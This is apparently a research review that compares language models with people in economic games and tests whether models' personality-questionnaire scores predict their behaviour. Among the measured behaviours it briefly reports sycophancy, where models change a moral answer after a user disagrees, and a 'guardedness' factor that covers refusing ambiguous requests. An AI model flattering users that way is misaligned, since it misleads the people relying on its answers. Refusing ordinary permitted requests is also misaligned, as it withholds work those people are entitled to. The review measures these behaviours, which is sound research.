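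People's first guesses average 36.7, but few people choose that number. Their guesses cluster between about 22 and 33, with a smaller cluster around 50 and above. Teo tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and found that each size mostly gave one or two numbers. The largest answered 44.44 at every temperature. This is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may have started from the highest number allowed instead of from 50.

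Higher temperatures spread a model's guesses around its usual answer without creating the separate clusters found in people. Pooling models with different settings increased the variation more, raising Teo's measure of relative spread from 0.109 for a single setting to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200. But the pool could still have a different mix of reasoning levels from the human population.

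To study learning, Teo used a ten-round public goods game in which four players each had 20 tokens per round. People's contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens per round at every model size. In a few settings, the 3-billion-parameter model's contributions fell, but less steeply than people's.

The largest model nevertheless looked like a conditional cooperator when asked directly. Teo told it what the others had contributed on average, from 0 to 20 tokens, and asked for its own contribution. For each extra token in that average, the model contributed 0.47 to 0.70 more, depending on temperature, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 more for human conditional cooperators. Teo concludes that the model has a human-like response but doesn't update it during the game.

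A model may respond to others' contributions with a human-like slope and still not reproduce the human decline, because the baseline contribution matters too. If each player gives 0.6 times what the others gave on average in the last round, contributions fall from 10 tokens to 6 and then to 3.6. If each player gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 times that average, contributions that start at 10 stay at 10.

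The last round is a clearer test of whether the model looks ahead, because a contribution can no longer encourage others to cooperate later. People reduce their contributions somewhat then. The 32-billion-parameter model distinguished between games with and without a fixed end, contributing 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when there was no fixed end. But when the prompt said that the current round was the last, the model contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature.

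These findings may not apply to larger models. Teo notes that frontier models in Affonso's experiments did defect in the last round, and suggests that only larger models may be able to look ahead to the end of a game.

Earlier chatbots instead reacted erratically. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard in trust games between November 2023 and January 2024. In one-round games, the models sent about as much as people did. They differed more from people in how much they returned and in games with up to six rounds, where their responses to the other player's moves looked random. The human benchmark was a single sample of 82 women. Each chatbot played both sides and produced several games in one answer, so its results were not independent.

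### A match across 121 games

The strongest case for aggregate matching comes from *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, which compared a model with people across many games. The human data came from more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona in 2014, who played single-round games for two players. Each player chose to cooperate or defect, and learned the other's choice only after both had decided. If both cooperated, each earned 10 points, and if both defected, each earned 5. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned S and the defector earned T. S ranged from 0 to 10 and T from 5 to 15, in whole points, which gives 121 games.

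Earlier researchers had sorted the human players into five types according to their choices across games. Optimists (20% of players) assume that the other player will cooperate, so they cooperate when T is below 10. Pessimists (21%) guard against the worst outcome and cooperate when S is above 5. Envious players (30%) want to do better than the other player and cooperate only when S is at least as large as T. Trustful players (17%) always cooperate, and the remaining 12% choose at random. These rules predict the following cooperation rates:

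| Example | Who cooperates, besides the trustful and half of the random players | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|
| S = 2, T = 13 (prisoner's dilemma) | Nobody | 23% |
| S = 2, T = 7 | Optimists | 43% |
| S = 8, T = 13 | Pessimists | 44% |
| S = 6, T = 9 | Optimists and pessimists | 64% |
| S = 8, T = 6 | Everyone else | 94% |

Average cooperation would barely distinguish the games with predicted rates of 43% and 44%, although the optimists cooperate in one and the pessimists in the other.

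The researchers had three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, play each game 20 times without persona prompts. Llama behaved most like people. They also calculated the Nash equilibrium, the cooperation rates that game theory predicts for self-interested players. In the table, the typical error is the square root of the average squared gap between the predicted and human rates.

| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Typical error |
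|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.0% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% | 0.89 | 18 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.8% | 0.79 | 25 points |
| Mistral 7B | 72.2% | 0.70 | 30 points |
| Nash equilibrium | 50.0% | 0.78 | 31 points |

The equilibrium's average cooperation rate is the closest to people's, two points away, but its error across individual games is the largest. Llama's average is 8 points too low, but it predicts much better where people cooperate. Some of its 18-point error is sampling noise, because a rate near 50% from 20 runs has a standard error of 11 points.

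With a simple prompt, Llama's choices looked almost random. The researchers rewrote the instructions, told the model to compare the payoffs step by step, and used Qwen to reject answers with faulty logic. They chose the versions of the step-by-step prompt and the filter that produced the most cooperation in games where S was at least as large as T, because they considered cooperation the only sensible choice there. The results for those games, 21 of the 121, are therefore not an independent test. Picking the best of three models also makes the match look somewhat better than it would for a model chosen in advance.

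New games offer a fairer test because there are no human results for the model to have memorised. The researchers added 320 games by extending S and T to cover every value from 0 to 20, and publicly registered their predictions and the design for a human experiment. Llama predicts high cooperation whenever S is at least as large as T, even outside the original range. The paper does not include human results for the new games, so it shows that Llama can make testable predictions, but not yet that they are right.

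The human experiment should also compare Llama with the five player types, which can predict behavior in the new games without a language model. When S and T are both 20, for example, the player types predict that 74% of players will cooperate, while the equilibrium rate is 60%, the point at which players earn the same from cooperating and defecting. A formula for inequality aversion fitted to the original games would be another useful comparison. If one of these simpler methods did as well as Llama, researchers would have little reason to use Llama for such forecasts.

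### Why many conditions are better than one

Matching people in many conditions is stronger evidence because a model is less likely to do it by accident. Suppose a model's cooperation rates were unrelated to people's and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. If the human rates were between 5% and 95%, the model would have a 10% chance of coming within five points in one game, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in all of five unrelated games. A model that cooperates 48% of the time in every game would match the festival players' overall average exactly, but it would be far off in most of the games.

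However, the 121 games amount to fewer than 121 separate tests. The five player types divide most of the grid into the five regions in the table of examples, and the predicted rate is constant within each region. A model that gets one game in a region right will probably do well on its neighbours too. Adding a few conditions in which likely rules lead to different choices can therefore be more informative than adding many similar ones. A single scripted defection is enough to distinguish tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation.

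Even a perfect match across the grid would not show whether the model contains anything like the human types. Each festival visitor played several games, so researchers could see that the same person cooperated in one game and defected in another. Llama's runs were separate for every game, so no simulated player can be followed from one game to the next. Its cooperation rates of 43% in one game and 44% in another could come from two different groups of simulated players, or from every run choosing at random with about the same odds.

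A match in games with a single choice also doesn't show how a model will treat a partner over time. Llama 3.1 8B tracked people very well across the festival games, but Gao and Raffo also tested it over 100 rounds. It cooperated more when its partner kept changing than when its partner stayed the same, while people cooperated about half as much when their partners kept changing.

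## Fitting preference models to models and people

Comparing a language model with people across many games produces a long list of rates, which structural estimation condenses into a few numbers. The researcher writes down a utility function, a formula for how much a player values each outcome, and finds the weights in it that make the player's actual choices most probable. Fitting the same formula to a language model and to people gives two sets of weights to compare. The researcher can also use the weights to predict choices in games that neither has played.

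### Envy and guilt

Several studies of language models use a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. For two players, it is

U = own payoff − α × max(other's payoff − own payoff, 0) − β × max(own payoff − other's payoff, 0).

The parameter α, often called envy, measures aversion to having less than the other player, and β, often called guilt, measures aversion to having more. Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. With β = 0.3, for example, being $10 ahead lowers a player's utility as much as losing $3 would. A purely selfish player has α = β = 0. Mei and colleagues estimated a single weight on the partner's payoff, whoever was ahead, so their objective could not separate envy from guilt.

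Choices with different payoffs narrow down each parameter. Suppose a responder in an ultimatum game over $10 accepts an offer of $2 but rejects an offer of $1. Rejecting is worth 0. Accepting $2 leaves the responder $6 behind and is worth 2 − 6α, so α must be below 0.33. Accepting $1 would leave the responder $8 behind and be worth 1 − 8α, so α must be above 0.125.

The guilt parameter β matters when a player could come out ahead. In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's choice before moving. If the first player has cooperated, the second can cooperate too, which gives both 65 points, or defect, which gives the second player 90 and the first 10. Defecting is worth 90 − 80β to the second player, who therefore cooperates only if β is above 25 ÷ 80, or 0.31. If mutual cooperation pays only 45 points each, the threshold rises to 0.56. A second player who cooperates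 when mutual cooperation pays 65 but defects when it pays 45 therefore has a β between 0.31 and 0.56. Testing more payoff sets would narrow the range.

Neither people nor language models are perfectly consistent, and a single odd choice could rule out every value of α and β. Researchers therefore add a noise parameter, λ. The probability of choosing option k is

exp(Uₖ ÷ λ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(Uⱼ ÷ λ).

The player almost always picks the option with the highest utility when λ is near zero, and picks almost at random when λ is very large. If one of two options is worth 5 points more than the other, its probability is 94% at λ = 1.8 and 67% at λ = 7.2. When researchers fit one set of parameters to a group of people, λ also reflects the differences between them, so a high λ doesn't mean that each person is erratic.

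### Similar envy, different guilt

*AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* (Chen, Hansen and Lu) summarises an experiment that fitted this formula, with one addition, to OpenAI's GPT-4o (the August 2024 version). In 50 sessions, GPT-4o played sequential prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games, each with six sets of payoffs. For every game, it stated what it would do in each role and what it expected the other player to do. The games came from an earlier experiment with people, which supplied the human estimates.

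| | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Envy (α) | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Guilt (β) | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Kantian weight (κ) | indistinguishable from zero | 0.10 |

The addition is the Kantian weight, named after Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only on rules that everyone could follow. It replaces the player's own payoff in the formula with

(1 − κ) × payoff expected from the other player's likely behaviour + κ × payoff if the other player acted the same way.

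If we ignore κ, the other two parameters predict what each player would do with $10. A responder who is offered s accepts if s − α(10 − 2s) is at least zero, so s must be at least 10α ÷ (1 + 2α). The minimum is $1.32 for GPT-4o and $1.21 for people. If offers are in whole dollars, both would reject $1 and accept $2.

In the dictator game, giving an amount g of up to half is worth

10 − g − β(10 − 2g) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)g.

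This rises with g only if β is above 0.5. GPT-4o's guilt of 0.67 therefore predicts that it gives $5, while a player with the human value of 0.24 gives nothing. The Kantian weight does not change these predictions. If chance decides who is the dictator, a player who imagines everyone giving g expects $5 on average, whatever g is. The weight therefore only makes self-interest count slightly less, which lowers the human threshold from 0.5 to 0.45. A researcher who compared only rejection rates would find a close match and miss the difference in generosity.

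People give about 30% on average, so the prediction that they give nothing is wrong. A single set of parameters describes one typical player and cannot reproduce a varied population. If 60% of people had a β of 0 and 40% had a β of 0.6, the average β would be 0.24. The formula would predict no giving at that average, although 40% of those people would give half. The linear formula also never predicts a gift of $3, except as noise or when β is exactly 0.5.

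The similarity in envy is also less certain than the difference in guilt. The team first estimated envy at only 0.035 for the same version of GPT-4o, which implies that the model would accept any offer above about 33 cents. Their first estimate of its guilt was 0.61, close to the later figure.

Even for guilt, GPT-4o's choices barely distinguish a β of 0.6 from one of 0.9, though they show that β is high if the formula is right. When the other player had cooperated, GPT-4o cooperated at least 90% of the time with every payoff set, including the one that requires a β above 0.56. People's rate ranged from 15% to 50% and mostly rose as cooperation became more rewarding. Chen, Hansen and Lu call GPT-4o's choices strikingly insensitive to payoffs and poorly connected to its expectations about the other player. Both findings are reasons to doubt that a payoff-based formula is the right description.

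### The Federal Reserve estimates

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) fitted the Fehr-Schmidt formula to a wider range of models. They tested ten open-weight models in two games, with about 120 answers per model in most cases. In the pie game, one player divides the money and the other chooses which part to take, so even a selfish player should divide it equally. The eight models with reported results for this game mostly did so, which suggests they could follow simple rules about dividing money.

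The other game was a version of the dictator game in which the recipient can refuse the offer, but the dictator then keeps everything. Most models offered close to half in at least some versions of the prompt. The paper gives its estimates as logarithms, and this table converts them to ordinary numbers:

| | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|
| People, from a meta-analysis | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 |
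| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 |
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 |

Cook and colleagues reverse the meanings that most economists give α and β, so the two human figures may be in the wrong columns. Either way, every model except Maverick has α and β values above both human figures. Cook and colleagues conclude that these models are more averse to inequality than people usually are.

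The direction of this difference is plausible, but its size is not. A guilt parameter above 1 means that a player who is ahead would rather throw away a dollar than keep it, because the player values a smaller lead more than the dollar. Eight of the nine models have a guilt parameter above 1, but the experiment did not test this behavior because it gave them no chance to throw money away.

The dictator game cannot determine these values precisely. Any β above 0.5 predicts an equal split, so the difference between 1.5 and 3.7 depends on how often a model deviates from that split and on the assumed form of the noise. Llama 4 Scout's standard error implies that its guilt parameter could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14. Envy is even harder to measure, because under this formula no dictator, envious or not, has a reason to give more than half. Rejections in an ultimatum game, or choices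 that let a player pay to reduce a lead, would be far more informative.

With the parameters estimated for Phi 4, the formula predicts an offer of exactly half only about 42% of the time, though Cook and colleagues consider the noise small.

Some models may also have mistaken the game for the ultimatum game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by writing that offers of around 40% to 50% are commonly accepted. Google's Gemma 3 wrote that it was betting that the other player would "accept something rather than nothing". Acceptance is irrelevant in this game, since a refusal leaves the dictator with the whole pot. A model that offered half to avoid a refusal would have misread the rules, but the formula would still record the offer as guilt. Gemma 3 offered nothing in every version of the prompt, and the researchers could not estimate its parameters because its answers never varied.

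Changing the model's role had a larger effect than any difference between people and models in the table would suggest. These are the approximate offers from the paper's regressions when the prompt did not ask for reasons:

| | Advising the dictator | Playing the dictator, third-person description | Playing the dictator, first-person description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
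| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |

An offer near zero implies a guilt parameter below 0.5, and an offer near half implies one above 0.5, so no single value describes Llama 4 Scout in both roles. The effect is also the opposite of the one in GPT-3.5, which was more generous as an adviser in the study by Schmidt and colleagues than it had been as a player.

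Rewriting the game as a currency trade moved most models towards self-interest. A trader can offer a buyer a discount, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The payoffs have the same structure as in the dictator game, but both Llama 4 models offered no discount. Cook and colleagues suggest that the new wording keeps models from recalling research on the dictator game. It also changes what the choice means, since few people would consider an unnecessary discount to an institutional buyer fair. The result shows that the estimates depend on the wording, but without human answers to the same text, it doesn't show whether wording affects models more than people.

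### Decisions by pairs

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) fitted a different formula to joint decisions about risk. They compared 764 people with 800 simulated players, all Llama 3.3 70B with a persona prompt that made it risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. Players chose among nine locations. Location 1 was worth 1 point, location 2 was worth 4, and so on up to 81, but higher-numbered locations carried a greater risk of a predator attack, which took away 10 points. After 120 rounds alone, each player spent 60 rounds with a partner. The two chose locations privately, then went to the midpoint and both received the outcome.

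The formula values each location at

w × closeness to the partner's expected choice + (1 − w) × the player's own value for the location.

A player with a w of 1 goes wherever the partner is expected to go, and a player with a w of 0 ignores the partner. When w is below 0, a modified formula has the player move the other way to counteract the partner. Partners always received the same payoff, so w measures deference to the partner's taste for risk, not willingness to share money.

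The average w was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for Llama. 42% of the Llama players had a w of zero or below, compared with 22% of people. But Llama's average depended heavily on who was paired with whom. It was 0.39 for a risk-averse and a neutral player, 0.31 for two risk-seeking players, 0.12 for a risk-seeking and a risk-averse player, and 0.00 for a risk-seeking and a neutral player. Okada and colleagues used equal numbers of each pairing. If they had used only risk-averse and neutral pairs, Llama would have appeared slightly more accommodating than people.

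Many of the other estimates were stuck at the edge of the range that the researchers allowed:

| | People | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Taste for risk at its maximum | 5% | 29% |
| Learning rate at its maximum | 21% | 32% |

For a player whose estimate is at the edge of the allowed range, a value outside it might fit better, so the average partly reflects where the researchers set the limit. The paper gives no such figure for w itself, but the software fits all four parameters together, so a limit on one can distort the estimate of another.

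The noise parameter may also distort w, because the researchers fixed it at the same value for everyone. A simulated player that chooses location 7 almost every time is more consistent than this value allows. The formula's partner term has a narrow peak around the partner's expected choice. If both partners favour location 7, raising w makes the predicted choices more consistent and improves the fit, even if neither player is deferring to the other. Some of the 0.31 for pairs of risk-seeking players could come from this effect. Fitting the noise separately for each player would show how much.

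Okada and colleagues also compared this formula with two others, one in which the player ignores the partner and one in which having a partner changes the player's own taste for risk. They used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a formula for fitting the choices and penalises it for each extra parameter. The formula with w scored best for 68% of people but only 53% of the Llama players, so for nearly half of those players, w comes from a formula that scored worse than another. The human figure was 90% before the researchers recalculated all the fits in the same way.

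None of the three formulas describes how partners respond to each other from one round to the next. A separate analysis found that people adjusted their choices after their partner moved, while the Llama players showed no clear reaction.

### Checking the estimates

One basic check is parameter recovery. The researcher simulates the choices of players with known parameters, fits the formula to those choices and compares the estimates with the true values. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) did this with simulated players who each made 60 two-option dictator choices. The correlation between true and estimated values was 0.97 for a formula with one parameter and 0.44 for a formula with nine. The formula with the best BIC had seven parameters and a correlation of only 0.63, so the formula that describes choices best may still give unreliable estimates of the individual weights.

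A formula with too few parameters can also bias the estimates. A player may contribute little because they give little weight to other people's payoffs, or because they fail to look ahead to later rounds. If the formula leaves out short-sightedness, a short-sighted player will look selfish. This can distort comparisons between language models and people, because a formula developed for human choices may omit the mistakes that language models tend to make.

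In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) therefore estimated preferences together with several kinds of imperfect decision-making, including short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last choice and random lapses. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games about shared resources. They told each model exactly what rule its partner would follow, so they didn't have to guess what the model expected its partner to do. The formula that included these imperfections predicted new choices better than versions that assumed perfect planning.

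Researchers can also tell a language model what to value and check whether the estimated weights match, which is hard to do with people. Abels and colleagues wrote persona prompts for 23 sets of priorities, and the correlation between the intended and estimated weights was between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. Individual estimates could still be far off. When the prompt told models to care only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight should have been 1. It averaged 0.88 in a public goods game and 0.99 in a game about preventing a collective loss, but 0.42 in a game about using a shared resource.

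The low figure has at least two possible explanations. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in that game, or the game may separate the motives poorly, since using less of the resource can also raise a player's own earnings. Simulating players with known weights would help distinguish between these explanations.

Another check is to predict choices left out of the fitting. Abels and colleagues set aside a quarter of the scenarios at a time, keeping all repetitions of a scenario together so that no test question also appeared in the fitting data. They also used the parameters from one game to predict choices in the others. These predictions had some value, but preferences estimated from simple allocation tasks did not consistently predict behaviour in the games.

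Chen, Hansen and Lu require such predictions because a few parameters can summarise almost any set of choices. Their tests outside the original games mainly use retrained versions of GPT-4o, so they don't show whether a guilt parameter of 0.67 predicts what the original model would do in a new game.

GPT-4o's choices as the second player in the prisoner's dilemma also fit a simpler rule, "cooperate unless the other player has defected", which ignores the size of the payoffs. A single new game could test whether guilt or this rule better explains the choices. Suppose the first player has cooperated, mutual cooperation gives each player 30 points, and defecting gives 90 to the second player and 10 to the first. Cooperating then requires a guilt parameter β above 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75. A player with a β of 0.67 would usually defect, while one who followed the rule would cooperate.

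Researchers can also find errors without new data by working out what the estimates imply. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an envy parameter of 0.454 for a Gemma model and states that the model accepts any positive offer in the ultimatum game. By the standard formula, a responder with that much envy would reject anything below about 24% of the pot. Either at least one of the two statements is wrong, or the study defines the parameter differently.

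A formula that passes all these checks still describes only what a language model chooses, not how it arrives at the choice. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of how language models choose between gambles, treats its fitted parameters as a "compact behavioral summary rather than a definitive mechanism". People seldom calculate α and β before they divide $10, so the same caution applies to them. A model might weigh the two payoffs, reproduce the equal split that is common in experiments with people, or follow a tendency toward fairness learned in training. All three processes could lead to the same $5 and the same estimate of guilt, but to different choices in a game that didn't resemble a familiar experiment.

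## Whether a model's dispositions hang together

A fitted guilt parameter or a questionnaire score is only useful if it describes more than the answers it came from. For example, we might predict that someone who scores high on an assertiveness questionnaire would send back a cold meal, even though no question mentioned restaurants. Human trait scores support such predictions modestly well, and psychologists know how far to trust them because they have checked how people's answers relate to one another and to what people do. Researchers have to repeat those checks for language models.

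### What gives a human trait score its meaning

People who agree with one statement about a trait tend to agree with others about the same trait. Factor analysis looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together across respondents, and treats each group as a sign of one underlying trait, or factor. The factor structure of a questionnaire is its set of factors, together with how strongly each item depends on them. For an item i that depends on one trait,

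answer to item i = τᵢ + λᵢ × trait + noise,

where λᵢ is the item's loading and τᵢ is the average answer of someone whose trait level is zero.

Measurement invariance means that an item has the same intercept (τ) and loading (λ) in two groups. According to *Position* (2025), comparisons between populations are not valid without it. For example, if the item "I speak up in meetings" has a loading of 1 in both groups, but an intercept of 1 for people and 2 for models, then a person with a trait level of 2 and a model with a trait level of 1 will both answer 3, although their traits differ. If the model's loading were zero, its answer would not depend on the trait at all.

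Predictive validity is how well a score predicts behaviour outside the questionnaire. The human benchmark is fairly low. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the correlation between a broad personality trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20 in people. Asking people what they intend to do in a specific situation predicts their behaviour better, with a correlation of about 0.47.

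Factor structure describes differences between respondents, and persona prompts can turn one model into many respondents. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) points out that the results then depend on how faithfully the model plays its roles. A model could simulate a population's factor structure well and still have no coherent traits of its own.

### A human-like score from incoherent answers

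Questionnaires often include reversed items to cancel out a habit of agreeing with everything. An extraversion test with answers from 1 to 5 might have two ordinary items, such as "I am talkative", and two reversed ones, such as "I am quiet", which the researcher scores as 6 minus the answer. A moderately outgoing person who answers 3 each time gets an average score of 3. A model that strongly agrees with all four statements gets 5, 5, 1 and 1, which also averages 3, even though it has described itself as both very talkative and very quiet.

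*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) compared models' answers with those of about a million people who had taken an online personality test and found that the models agreed with both extravert and introvert statements. A second questionnaire failed the test of measurement invariance between models and people.

Some newer models still have this problem, though mainly on one trait. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave models from early 2026 a questionnaire on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). One check on such a scale is Cronbach's α, which is close to 1 when the items rise and fall together. For k items with an average correlation of r̄, it is roughly

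α = k × r̄ ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r̄].

For extraversion, α was 0.17, which implies that the eight items had an average correlation of only about 0.02. Without the reversed items, α was 0.93. The other four traits had values between 0.63 and 0.80, so their items were reasonably coherent.

*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) described the structure behind models' answers as largely arbitrary, but researchers can build human factor structure into simulated respondents. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) does this by starting each simulated respondent with a set of trait values. On 20 held-out items, the similarity between simulated and human loadings was 0.85 to 0.87 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.99 between two halves of a human sample. The correlations between traits matched people's even better, partly because the researchers had supplied the human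 correlations. This method could help simulate a population, but its results are not evidence about the model's own dispositions.

### Self-description and behaviour

The best-known test of whether models' trait scores predict their behaviour comes from Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*. They gave 12 post-trained models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama and Qwen, questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation (self-control and pursuit of goals). The models then did tasks that measured five behaviours:

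- Risk-taking: how many of 32 cards a model turned over when good cards earned points and bad ones lost them.
- Stereotyping: how strongly it linked social groups with good or bad words.
- Overconfidence: how far its confidence in factual answers exceeded their accuracy.
- Inconsistency: how much its confidence changed when it reviewed an answer.
- Sycophancy: how often it changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.

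The models' questionnaire answers looked coherent but predicted little of their behaviour. In the post-trained models, higher self-regulation went with higher conscientiousness and lower neuroticism, as it does in people. These links were weaker and less consistent in the base models. About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and only 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance.

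Pooling the models could also hide opposite patterns. Agreeable people tend to be more sycophantic, and the same was true of the six large models. In the six small models, higher agreeableness went with less sycophancy, and across all 12 there was no clear association.

Larger models did somewhat better. The share of associations in the human direction, significant or not, was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only the Qwen result was clearly above chance. With 12 models, there is about a one in four chance that at least one would do this well by luck.

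The design also makes a link hard to find. The figure of 0.20 in people comes from comparing different individuals, whereas Han and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each model to test whether it was more sycophantic in the runs where it rated itself as more agreeable. Each model's 27 runs differed only in the system prompt, temperature and random seed, so the trait scores probably varied little. Few people would expect such small differences between repeats of a questionnaire to predict a person's behaviour.

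Persona prompts produced larger differences in the trait scores. When the prompt described the model as agreeable, its agreeableness score rose sharply, but its sycophancy hardly changed.

Taubenfeld and colleagues avoided the problem of small variations by comparing 25 different models. Each model rated its agreement with statements about the advice it gives, from 1 to 7, and then advised users in scenarios built from the same statements, so the questions closely matched the behaviour. All 25 models scored below the midpoint of 4 on impulsiveness, endorsing ideas such as thinking before acting. Yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half the scenarios.

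That contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. The analysis covered only scenarios in which fewer than 70% of annotators agreed, so people's own choices were also fairly evenly split. A self-rating of 3 out of 7 also doesn't correspond to any particular percentage of impulsive choices, and a person who gave that rating might give similar advice. The ranking of the models is better evidence because it doesn't require converting one scale to the other. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait were often not the ones whose advice showed more of it.

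### More specific questions

Broad traits predict specific behaviour poorly in people too, so the questionnaires might be at fault. Kocielnik and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of the 2025 study, tested this on 11 models with similar tasks. Besides the Big Five, they asked about the behaviour itself, with statements such as "I intend to flip cards carefully".

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average, excluding the stereotyping task. Big Five scores had almost no correlation with behaviour, at 0.07 or less. On the stereotyping task, the correlation was −0.59, meaning that models gave more stereotyped answers in the runs where they stated a stronger intention to avoid bias.

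The 0.40 is close to the human figure for intentions, but it may not reflect a stable disposition. Each set of questions concerned one of two opposite policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, and models tended to adopt the policy they had just been asked about. Moving the task to a new conversation removes that influence:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
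| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the models' stated intentions correlated fairly well between the two settings (r = 0.59), but their behaviour did not (r = −0.02). Answering the questions had apparently changed what the models did next. When the tasks were combined, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clear positive correlation across conversations. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, the most human-like model in the 2025 study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

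### Traits that human questionnaires may miss

A defender of model psychology could reply that models have stable traits of their own, which questionnaires about parties and anxiety were never designed to find. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. They gave 50 models 45 human questionnaires, reduced each questionnaire to one score and looked for the principal component, the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most.

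This component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores, and the next for 12.0%. Scores on an empathy questionnaire had an absolute correlation of 0.95 with the first component, so it accounts for about 89% of the differences between models on that questionnaire. A researcher who ranked models by empathy would mostly be ranking them on something that also drives their answers about mindfulness and the need for certainty.

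Plisiecki and colleagues call one component of models' questionnaire answers the Pinocchio dimension, because it partly reflects how readily a model attributes experience to itself. Models at one end agree more with statements about feelings, bodily sensations and inner speech. To test this interpretation, the researchers had three psychology interns who didn't know the hypothesis rate 300 questionnaire items on six properties. Items about inner life tended to go with higher scores on the component, and socially desirable items with lower ones. Social desirability had the stronger association, so the dimension also reflects how flatteringly a model describes itself. Together, the six properties explained only 22% of the variation in how items related to the component, so much of what it measures remains unclear.

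The researchers also asked the models to answer as a typical person. They then built a score from the models' original answers, using only the items on which the models disagreed more without this instruction than with it. This score had a correlation of 0.86 with the component. The result fits the idea that models differ more in what they attribute to themselves than in what they believe about people, though some of the correlation arises because the score and the component are calculated from the same answers.

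Closely related models can score very differently on this dimension. GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.3, while scores across all models ranged from −10.3 to 8.1. A high score means that a model endorses statements about having experiences, which is not evidence that it has them. The study did not test whether scores on this dimension predict a model's behavior.

### A questionnaire written for language models

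Contreras ran that kind of test with a questionnaire about things that chatbots actually do. It contained 240 statements such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", along with 60 multiple-choice scenarios. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times in separate conversations. Factor analysis of the statements produced five factors, which kept 100 of them:

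- Responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- Deference: staying within the request and withholding judgment.
- Guardedness: caution, and refusing ambiguous requests.
- Boldness: original, confident and opinionated answers.
- Verbosity: preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help.

The questionnaire is excellent by the usual internal standards. Cronbach's α was at least 0.93 for every factor, and the same structure appeared in both halves of the runs. To test whether the questionnaire predicted behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the five factors, and three judge models rated all of them. The first two columns below show correlations across the 25 models. The last two show the reliability of people's ratings, which would be 1 if the ratings contained no noise.

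| Factor | Self-report and people | Judge models and people | Reliability, single replies | Reliability, averaged by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

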